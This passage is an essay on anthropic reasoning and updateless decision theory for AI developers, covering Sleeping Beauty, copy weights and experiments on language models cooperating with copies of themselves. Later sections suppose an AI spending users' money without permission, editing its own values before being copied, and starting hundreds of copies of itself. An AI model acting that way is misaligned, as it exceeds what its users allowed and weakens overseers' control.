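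The main alternative is Elga's principle of indifference, which says that, within a given world, you should give equal credence to every position you can't tell apart from your own. Adlam replies that indifference can't be a basic rule of rationality, because it gives different answers depending on how you divide up the possibilities. Some recent writers on physics also doubt that self-locating credences have an objective basis. *Realism about the external world* (2026) notes that a third-person physical theory doesn't determine what you should believe about your own place in it, so you have to bring in a principle from outside physics. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) concludes that there is probably no way to derive rationally compelling probabilities of this kind, whether for quantum branches, other universes or simulations.

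DiGiovanni doesn't claim that any experiment could confirm such a principle. In his 2026 essay *How to not do decision theory backwards*, he argues that some reasons need no further support, and one of his examples is that it seems arbitrary to give symmetrical outcomes unequal probabilities. So he and Adlam disagree about whether it can be reasonable to hold a principle that nothing could test and that people can consistently reject.

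### A loss that is visible only from Sunday

DiGiovanni also has to answer Briggs's Dutch book, which guarantees a loss for a thirder who follows evidential decision theory. In the first of his two cases, Beauty can make a commitment on Sunday. She sees that the two bets together lose money, so she commits to refusing the second. Her credences don't prevent this commitment, because she has nothing to update on yet.

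If she can't commit, she wakes up having already taken the first bet. In the version of the book with ε set to $1, refusing the second bet leaves her with a gain of $17 on heads or a loss of $14 on tails. As a thirder, she values this at

1/3 × $17 − 2/3 × $14 ≈ −$3.67

Accepting the second bet leaves her with a certain loss of $2. That would look foolish to her on Sunday, but she is choosing later, and by her present beliefs she would expect to lose more by refusing.

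A critic might say that Beauty doesn't hold a belief if she would commit herself to ignoring it. DiGiovanni replies that a decision theory ranks the available actions, and a commitment removes some of them. Beauty uses her credence whenever she still has a choice. Other critics think every decision should be the best one according to a fixed prior, whatever one has learned since. DiGiovanni can't refute this view, but he points out that the Dutch book doesn't independently support it, because the argument persuades only people who already hold the view.

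DiGiovanni's 2026 essay applies the same thought more widely. In its example, a friend plays a complicated dice game because playing feels right, and then picks the probabilities that would make it a good bet. The friend has reasoned backwards, because a choice should be based on beliefs and values. DiGiovanni thinks this arguably undermines most Dutch book arguments, which reject an agent's beliefs because of the choices they lead to.

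One of DiGiovanni's readers compared the evidential thirder's double counting to a mistake in mixing purple paint. You can add red before or after the blue, but if you add it both times, the result isn't purple. DiGiovanni answered that SIA and EDT serve different purposes, since SIA is about what the world is like and EDT is about what to do. He added that he isn't trying to produce the bets that looked best in advance.

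Wei Dai raised a different worry, that agents able to edit themselves will often have reason to become updateless, so in the long run almost nobody may still be updating on self-locating evidence. If such updating is correct, it would be strange for it to die out. DiGiovanni replied that those agents will be following commitments their predecessors made, and that he has no such predecessor.

This makes the evidential thirder consistent but doesn't show that her credence is correct. DiGiovanni still depends on the principles behind his derivation to show that.

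### Science in a very large world

A more direct argument for self-locating beliefs is that science may need them. Bostrom's *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* (2002), like his argument about duplicate brains, starts from an infinite universe in which random processes, such as black holes emitting particles, produce every possible human brain state. Every possible human observation is therefore made by somebody somewhere.

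Compare two theories of such a universe. According to the first, the radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin, which is what astronomers measure. According to the second, it is 3.1 kelvin. Both theories give a probability of almost 1 to someone getting a reading of 2.7, so if the evidence is only that someone got this reading, it favors neither theory. The same goes for every other observation. Specifying that the reading is real and not a hallucination doesn't help, because random processes also produce working thermometers in unusually cool or warm places.

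Bostrom's solution is to treat the evidence as "*we* measured 2.7" and apply SSA. Almost everyone who measures the radiation properly gets 2.7 if the first theory is true, but only people who are deluded or in very unusual places do if the second is true. A random observer is therefore far more likely to get 2.7 if the first theory is true. He illustrates the rule with three people in separate rooms. If a coin lands heads, two have black beards and one has a white beard, and if it lands tails, the numbers are reversed. If you see a black beard in the mirror, your credence in heads should rise from 1/2 to 2/3.

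This question could matter for much more than cosmology. *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026) argues that if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, almost all our beliefs, except those about fundamental physics, are beliefs about where we are among the branches.

Someone who shares DiGiovanni's views can't use this argument without further support. Bostrom starts with the verdict that astronomers aren't wasting their time, then looks for a principle that supports it. The 2026 essay criticizes this kind of reasoning. DiGiovanni mentions a closely related intuition, that we know we aren't Boltzmann brains. He doesn't reject it, but he asks for a deeper reason to accept it than its being obvious.

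Bostrom's solution also requires deluded observers to be rare. In some cosmological models, Boltzmann brains far outnumber people who evolved on planets. If you give equal credence to being each observer with your experiences, you should then conclude that you are probably a Boltzmann brain and that your memories of learning physics are false. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that without some built-in preference among hypotheses, we would have to draw the same conclusion even in a universe with no Boltzmann brains. It also argues that with a suitable prior, observers will make ordinary inferences even if they know their universe is full of Boltzmann brains. If so, counting observers isn't enough to justify trusting science.

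Your values could also determine how you bet on whether you are a Boltzmann brain. Adlam points out that most Boltzmann brains vanish before they could enjoy any winnings, so you could reasonably decide not to care how their bets turn out. You would then always bet that you aren't one.

### How the copy weight changes what an agent learns

An updateless agent can also act on Bostrom's evidence without using SSA. Suppose the agent adds up the winnings of everyone in the three rooms, and considers a policy of betting on heads if its beard is black. Two people win if the coin lands heads and one person loses if it lands tails, so the agent will risk up to $2 to win $1, as would someone with a credence of 2/3 in heads.

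This works because the agent cares twice as much when twice as many people win. Neither Bostrom nor Christiano works out what happens with other copy weights, but Christiano's calculator bet makes the calculation short. Keep the 50% prior, the 1% error rate and the $1 prize, but let a losing bet cost $L, and suppose that the N copies' calculators make their errors independently. Let K be the number of copies that see "true". The agent accepts if

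½ × E[v(K) | true] × 1 > ½ × E[v(K) | false] × L

where E stands for the expected value. The largest acceptable loss is therefore the first expected value divided by the second. If copies add up, this is 99, as before, however many copies there are. If duplicates add nothing, v(K) is 1 whenever at least one copy sees "true", so the ratio is (1 − 0.01^N)/(1 − 0.99^N).

| Number of copies (N) | Copies add up | v(n) = √n | Duplicates add nothing |
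|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $99 | $99 | $99 |
| 2 | $99 | $71 | $50 |
| 10 | $99 | $32 | $10 |
| 100 | $99 | $13 | $1.58 |
| 1,000 | $99 | $10 | $1.00 |

When there is only one copy, all three agents trust the calculator equally. With a thousand copies, an agent that places no extra value on duplicates bets at even odds, as though it had no calculator. At least one copy is almost certain to see "true" whether or not the statement is true, and the agent doesn't care how many do. The agent still faces Bostrom's puzzle, although it has no self-locating credences. The copy weight therefore determines how the agent responds to evidence as well as how much it values its copies.

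This is a serious problem for bounded copy weights, which Armstrong's method can use to handle infinitely many copies. Suppose each extra copy counts half as much as the one before. With a thousand copies, the total weight is close to its upper limit whether 990 of them see "true" or only about ten do, so the agent again bets at almost even odds.

Such an agent might avoid the problem by treating people as duplicates only if their whole lives are the same, but not in a world as large as Bostrom's. If the thousand people differ in other ways, each counts separately and the agent will again risk $99. In Bostrom's world, however, every variation on a life occurs many times, so some people with each variation see "true" and others see "false".

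Unequal concern does much less harm than diminishing concern. Suppose the agent gives some people ten times as much weight as others, and each person's weight is fixed whatever they see. Each person still has a 99% chance of seeing "true" if the statement is true and a 1% chance if it is false, so the weights cancel and the agent will risk $99. The agent can therefore favor some of its copies and still learn from a calculator. It stops learning only if a person counts for less because others have seen the same thing.

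Averaging works if it includes everyone, even those who see "false". The population is then the same size whether the statement is true or false, and the agent again risks up to $99. If it averages only over those who see "true", it risks just $1. The same mistake occurs in Dai's case of the 100 people from the street, where averaging only over those who hear "heads" makes the announcement worthless.

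These values can be compared with the odds they lead to in the presumptuous philosopher case:

| How the agent values copies | Calculator bet, many copies | Presumptuous philosopher |
|---|---|---|
| Copies add up | 99 to 1 | A trillion trillion to 1 |
| v(n) = √n | About 10 to 1 | A trillion to 1 |
| Average over everyone | 99 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Duplicates add nothing | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

An agent that counts every copy in full learns normally but makes the presumptuous philosopher's bets. If it reduces the copy weight to avoid those bets, it also learns less from its instruments. An agent that averages over everyone gets sensible odds in both cases but makes the strange bets about humanity's survival. Halfers and thirders face the same trade-offs. SIA matches the first row, SSA with a wide reference class the third, and SSA with the minimal class the last.

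### What each side must accept

People who keep self-locating beliefs have to rely on a principle they can't test and choose between versions of it that disagree about the coin. If they are also evidential decision theorists who update by SIA, they have to accept the second bet in Briggs's Dutch book unless they have committed to refusing it. But keeping these beliefs lets them say that a reading of 2.7 kelvin is evidence about the radiation for everyone who gets it, whatever that person cares about.

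People who translate these beliefs into values have to give that up. In a large enough world, an updateless agent that adds up its copies' gains will act on the reading just as an astronomer would, but its probabilities for the two theories don't change. If you ask it which theory is true, it can tell you only its prior and which theory it will act on. A second agent with the same prior and the same thermometer, but for which duplicates add no value, may act on the other theory. More readings of the same kind won't remove this difference, because the agents already agree on what the readings are and how likely each theory makes them.

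Adlam suggests a more honest way to state conclusions of this sort. One should tell people that they should give a high credence to being in a simulation *if* they care equally about all their identical copies, not simply that they are probably in one. In a world as large as Bostrom's, claims about the temperature of the radiation would need the same qualification.

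## What would a developer still have to specify?

The developer of an updateless AI doesn't have to choose between SSA and SIA, but still has to supply at least six other things:

- a prior over possible worlds, and the moment at which the AI stops revising it
- whether its values can refer to "me" or "my user", or only to the world as a whole
- how it combines the gains of different individuals, for example by adding or averaging them
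- how much an outcome is worth when it happens to several identical copies
- which other agents' decisions it treats as linked to its own
- how it divides gains with agents that are different from it

None of these has a neutral default. For example, a program that scores each instance's result and adds up the scores gives every copy full weight, even if its developer never thought about copies.

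### One program, three settings

Suppose an operator tosses a fair coin and starts one instance of a program on heads or a thousand on tails. Each instance can pay £x for a ticket that pays £1 if a thousand instances are running, and it keeps its own winnings. Before deciding, each instance may check its own log of how many instances there are. Each log has an independent 1% chance of showing the wrong number.

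The program gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each and chooses its policy from outside. The developer can set it to add up its instances' winnings, to average them, or to give duplicate winnings no extra value. These are the highest prices it will pay:

| Setting | Without a log | Log shows one instance | Log shows a thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies add up | £0.999 | £0.91 | £0.99999 |
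| Average over instances | £0.50 | £0.01 | £0.99 |
| Duplicates add nothing | £0.50 | £0.50 | £0.99 |

The averaging program gives the log the same weight an outsider would give any instrument that is right 99% of the time. The adding program still pays up to 91 pence after its log shows one instance, because if a thousand instances are running, about ten of them have a log that wrongly shows one, and the program counts the winnings of all ten.

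The program that gives duplicates no value ignores a log that shows one instance, for the same reason that an agent with those values and many copies ignores Christiano's calculator. But it uses a log that shows a thousand instances, because the log would rarely show that by mistake if there were only one. A developer who tested this program and the averaging one without the log would find no difference between them, but with the log, one pays fifty times as much as the other for the same ticket.

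### When to freeze the prior

An updateless agent judges its policies by a fixed prior, so a developer has to decide when to fix it. Abram Demski illustrates the risk of fixing it too early with a version of the counterfactual mugging in which Omega returns every week to ask for another $100, always because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week to an agent whose policy is to pay. An agent whose prior was fixed before the toss pays every week forever, because the reason for the first payment applies equally to all the others. If the prior was instead fixed after the agent learned the result, the agent never pays, so it also gives up a policy that looked very profitable beforehand.

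Demski's other example involves a strange world that the agent should have learned to ignore. Suppose its prior gives a 50% chance of finding itself in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards richly reward agents whose policy is to update in the ordinary way, including on Earth. An updateless agent on Earth will then refuse to pay Omega, however much evidence it has that it isn't in Lizard World. A prior broad enough to let an agent learn about almost anything will probably include many such worlds.

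The developer could try to give the AI a human's prior instead, but nobody can write one down exactly. Demski imagines that we have narrowed the human prior to two candidates and a superintelligent AI could work out which is right. If the AI kept a fixed, even mixture of the two, the wrong one might lead it to do something people would consider catastrophic. We would want it to learn which candidate is correct and stop giving weight to the other. So even a developer who favors updateless choice has a reason to let the AI revise some of its starting assumptions.

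### Whose gains count

Two instances of one model often work for different users. If each tries to get the best result for "my user", they have indexical values even though their code is identical. Suppose that in Christiano's button case, the money belongs to the two copies' users. An AI that values only its own user refuses to press the button once it knows it is A, even though both users, before they knew which copy they would get, would have preferred an AI that presses it. An AI that values both users equally presses it, and A's user then has a good reason to complain.

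If the developer leaves this unspecified, instances may compete when they should cooperate, or give away a user's money without permission. An AI that can edit itself may also make the choice itself, because a selfish agent that expects to be copied has a reason to change its values before the copying happens.

The rules for combining gains and weighting copies also affect whether an AI chooses to make more copies of itself. Suppose a running instance earns £1, and for £100 the AI can start 999 identical instances that earn £1 each. The thousand instances share the cost equally, so each ends up with 90 pence. If the AI adds up its instances' net earnings, the total rises from £1 to £900 and it starts them all. If it averages their net earnings or gives duplicates no extra value, the result falls from £1 to 90 pence and it starts none.

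But a developer who gives duplicates no value just to discourage copying also gets an AI that can ignore a reliable log.

### Which decisions are linked

Exact copies with the same inputs make the same decision, but instances of a language model are rarely exact copies. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that to be exact copies, two agents would need the same underlying model stored at the same numerical precision, the same surrounding software and the same instructions. The developer therefore has to decide how similar another agent must be before the AI treats that agent's decision as linked to its own.

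Kundu and colleagues represent similarity by a number b between 0 and 1. An agent that considers abandoning a plan assumes that each similar agent will make the same change with probability b and otherwise keep to the plan. The agent treats the others as independent if b is 0, and reasons as though it were choosing for all of them if b is 1.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player can give up one point to give the other player two. Suppose both players betray, and if one switches to cooperating, the other also switches with probability b. The expected gain from switching is b × 1 − (1 − b) × 1, or 2b − 1, so cooperating is better if b is above 1/2. The threshold changes with the payoffs, but an agent that uses this rule needs some value for b.

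Small differences matter more in large groups. Kundu and colleagues prove that if n agents all have similarity b and follow a plan that none wants to abandon, the plan falls short of the best common plan by at most 1 − b^(n−1) times the range of possible payoffs. With two agents and a similarity of 99%, the loss is at most 1% of the range. With a thousand equally similar agents, the limit is more than 99.99% of the range, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

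They also tested nine language models in a prisoner's dilemma, telling each one how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. Six models always betrayed at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini betrayed at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in seven of ten trials, but never at 100%. The older GPT-4o chose more or less at random.

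The six models that cooperated seemed to do so for their own benefit, not out of concern for the other player. Another model analyzed their reasoning and found that it mostly focused on getting a high payoff for themselves and rarely mentioned the total. As the stated similarity rose, their reasoning more often included the argument that similar reasoners would make the same choice. So these models were changing which decisions they treated as linked, not how much they valued each other.

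That view was not very reliable. Some models cooperated less when the researchers described the same measure in terms of differences instead of similarities. Some cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to scores that were random noise. An agent that misjudges whether it is linked to another player will either cooperate with a player who betrays it or betray its own copy.

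### Dividing the gains

Two identical agents in identical positions have nothing to bargain about, because neither can follow a policy that gains at the other's expense. Agents that differ may both benefit from cooperating and still disagree about how to divide the gains. Armstrong therefore considers ADT incomplete without a fair, or at least agreed, way to divide them.

Suppose two different programs can earn £10 together if their demands add up to no more than £10. One always asks for half, while the other asks for a share in proportion to its work, which comes to £6. Their demands add up to £11, so they get nothing. Either rule would have worked if both programs had used it, so it isn't enough for each developer to choose a reasonable rule separately.

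An AI that chooses its own rule may choose too early. In an example from DiGiovanni, Alice worries about a costly conflict with Bob and commits to accepting any offer above 20%. She later learns of a different policy that would have given her more bargaining power, but she is already committed.

### Could the AI work it out?

In 2025 DiGiovanni gave a reason to doubt that a developer could leave these questions to the AI, even though it might eventually be much better at philosophy than any human. He imagines two copies of an extremely capable AI that has the values its developers wanted. They are considering whether to cooperate with superintelligences in other universes, and one copy estimates a probability of 0.213 that a certain group of them makes decisions similarly. The other asks why it trusts the principles behind that number. The first replies that they have worked well in the past,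 but the copies need some such principles to decide what counts as working well and whether past success matters in such a different case. They consider following an idealized version of their developers' views, but then realize that they don't know what "idealized" should mean.

DiGiovanni is concerned with concepts that help determine whether a decision counts as a catastrophic mistake, when nobody can clearly check which view of those concepts is correct. Besides anthropics, his examples include decision theory, how to set priors, and what makes a philosophical argument good. Showing that an AI writes working code or predicts the weather well doesn't establish that we would accept its attitude to anthropic reasoning after careful thought. The first AIs that people hand such questions to will also shape their successors' views, so a bad starting point could last.

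The three ticket-buying programs illustrate the difficulty. Suppose they have no log and the ticket costs 60 pence. By its own standard, the program that adds up copies expects to gain

½ × 1,000 × £0.40 − ½ × £0.60 = £199.70

by buying. The program that gives duplicates no value expects to lose 10 pence. If each program considers adopting the other's setting, it finds that the change would make its bets worse. Both could be perfectly consistent and think for as long as they liked without agreeing. An AI can find errors in its calculations this way, but if it judges every possible change by its present values, it will usually keep those values.

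People sometimes change their values after reflection, and a developer could build an AI that does too. The developer would then have to specify which kinds of reflection count as improvement and which count as manipulation or random drift. DiGiovanni lists this among the questions nobody can settle by testing.

He also doubts that views on these concepts are just preferences in the usual sense, although he acknowledges that this is controversial and doesn't rest his argument on it. If he is right, a developer can't choose a copy weight just by asking people how much they care about duplicates, because an attitude to anthropic reasoning may be reasonable or unreasonable regardless of what people want. If Armstrong is right that ADT needs only values and world priors, there may be no further fact for the AI to discover. In either case, the AI's conclusions depend on the standards it has when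 it starts thinking.

An AI can often delay an irreversible decision while it or its developers think further, so DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that humans must settle everything now. But the AI needs some attitude to these questions to judge which decisions are irreversible and how long to wait.

### Changing a frozen plan

A developer could reduce the damage from a bad prior by letting an updateless agent revise it for some reasons and not others. The LessWrong wiki article *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes this as an attempt to combine the advantages of updating and not updating. Macé, Clifton and Kollin develop the idea in *Open-minded updatelessness* for agents that haven't thought of every possibility. They worry that competition will push early AI systems to commit themselves before thinking carefully, since the first to make a credible threat can often force the others to give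 way.

A *closed-minded* updateless agent that thinks of a new possibility ignores it and keeps its plan. An *open-minded* one works out what prior it should have started with if it had thought of the possibility then. Among the policies that fit what it has already done, it follows the one that is best by that revised prior. This differs from Bayesian updating, which shifts probability among possibilities the agent already had in mind.

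Their example is a game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Alice's opponent moves first but can predict her perfectly. Alice gets 0 if only the opponent swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. She plans never to swerve, expecting the opponent to predict this and swerve first.

To her surprise, the opponent drives straight on. Alice now realizes that the opponent might be "crazy" and drive straight on whatever she does. Let p be the probability she should have given this at the start. By the revised prior, never swerving is worth −10p, because she crashes only if the opponent is crazy. Swerving when the opponent doesn't is worth −1. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves whenever p is above 1/10. If p should have been 1/2, for example, the two policies are worth −5 and −1. A closed-minded Alice drives straight on and may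 crash.

A sane opponent can exploit this. If they know that driving straight on will make Alice think of crazy drivers and swerve, they will do it, and she will get −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues consider a version of Alice who revises her plan only if nobody could exploit the change. She can't be bullied in this way, but she crashes into crazy drivers. Macé and colleagues prefer the exploitable Alice, because her policy is best according to the prior she now accepts.

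Open-mindedness helps an agent that has left out a possibility, but Macé and colleagues don't specify how the agent should set its new prior. They also leave open whether it should be open-minded about its values. An AI that gives duplicates no value, and isn't open-minded about its values, could discover many new possible worlds and still give duplicates no value in any of them.

DiGiovanni suggests letting the agent make any change that a "maximally wise" version of itself would endorse. But the agent needs a definition of "maximally wise", and it could choose a bad one. In his example, an AI defines the term partly by its current principles for setting priors. The AI later stops thinking that it should use priors at all, but its commitment still requires it to use them.

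### Which earlier self decides?

An agent that becomes updateless late in life also has to choose which of its priors to use. Wei Dai and DiGiovanni discussed this in the comments on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. DiGiovanni thinks the agent should use the prior it has when it becomes updateless, which lets it keep the conclusions it has already drawn from its place in the world.

Dai imagined that DiGiovanni, still unsure about becoming updateless, resolves that if he ever does, he will use his prior from 2024 and not whatever prior he has by then. When the time comes, he could do that. But he could also reason that at 15 he would have made the same resolution about his prior at that age if he had known about updatelessness. It was a historical accident that he didn't, and he can now correct it. Dai couldn't see what would stop DiGiovanni from going back to the prior he had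 at 15.

DiGiovanni replied that from his own point of view there was no mistake to correct. He thinks the benefit of not updating lies in the future, so if a commitment won't help from now on, he has no reason to act as though he had made it. Another commenter asked why anyone's present self should get to fix their decisions forever, and whether DiGiovanni would have wanted his ten-year-old self to have that power.

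DiGiovanni's answer works well for an agent that knows what it is trying to achieve now. But Dai argued that people don't have a fixed decision theory and utility function to consult, and are instead persuaded by philosophical ideas, which might one day lead them to adopt an older prior. A language model that has learned from human arguments could be in a similar position. Its developer can at least choose a date for the prior in advance, but has several candidates, such as the end of initial training or the day the model goes into use. An earlier date commits the model to assumptions from before it had learned very much, while a later one lets whatever happened during training shape the prior.

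### What training may already decide

Developers may be making some of these choices without noticing. One reader of Christiano's calculator post argued that reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that leads to reward, could teach identical copies to count themselves twice. The claim is based on reasoning rather than an experiment, but a simple numerical example can illustrate it.

Suppose 100 copies each check the same statement on their own calculator, and 99 get the right answer. In each round, the trainer randomly picks either the copies that saw "true" or the copies that saw "false", and lets them bet that their calculator is right. Each bet wins $1 if the calculator is right and loses $1,000 if it is wrong. The trainer then rewards or penalizes each copy in the group according to the group's total winnings.

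- In half the rounds, the 99 correct copies bet. They win $99 in total, so training strengthens betting 99 times by 99 units, or 9,801 units in all.
- In the other half, the one mistaken copy bets. It loses $1,000, so training weakens betting once by 1,000 units.

Training therefore favors the bet, even though accepting it loses an average of $450.50 per round. This result depends on details a developer might consider purely technical. The copies learn to refuse if the trainer averages the effect over the copies that bet in each round, so that betting gains 99 units or loses 1,000. They also learn to refuse if the trainer rewards each copy only for its own winnings.

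Experimental evidence suggests that training can change a model's view of linked decisions. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on stories in which it faced a copy of itself. They sampled 16 answers to each story and scored each answer by its choice's average result against the other 15. If eight answers cooperate and eight betray, a cooperating answer scores about −0.07 and a betraying one about 1.07. Training therefore makes betrayal more likely, even though each answer would score 1 if all cooperated and 0 if all betrayed.

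After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. Its answers to more abstract questions also changed. On a benchmark of 130 questions about decision theory, 24 answers switched from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two switched the other way. Kimi also called cooperation with a twin irrational in 18 of 20 trials, up from none of 20 before training.

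The researchers designed the training to make this effect easy to produce, and they think it very unlikely that companies train their products on games so close to a twin prisoner's dilemma. Pressure toward CDT may be much weaker in more varied training, and developers may be able to reverse it easily. But Kimi's philosophical opinions also changed, even though its trainers rewarded only its choices in the games.

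Other training seems to have pushed models in the opposite direction. The same researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the correct decision theory 100 times each, and every answer was functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless choice. Some developers are aware of such tendencies. Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, quoted by Kundu and colleagues, found that more capable models tended to be more favorable to EDT. The decision theory benchmark showed the same pattern, especially among Anthropic's models, but its creators don't know the cause.

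*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports an informal test of seven models in early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven gave heads a probability of 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty and took only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. The test was small, and its author warns that the wording of the question may have affected the answers. After reading a series of posts defending double halfing, Claude sometimes adopted that position with 55% confidence. The models may have learned the thirder answer from their training texts or from the preferences of human raters, or they may have found it the most convincing.

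The author considers it very good news that the models combine thirder credences with a theory like functional decision theory. Whether it is depends on how the models use those credences. If a model chooses its policy from outside, its answer of 1/3 doesn't affect its bets. But if it is an evidential thirder that adds up the results for its copies, it counts the copies twice and will pay up to 80 pence for Beauty's tails coupon. A model's stated opinions don't reveal which kind it is. A developer could find out more by offering it the coupon at 75 pence, although a refusal would still leave the copy weight unknown.
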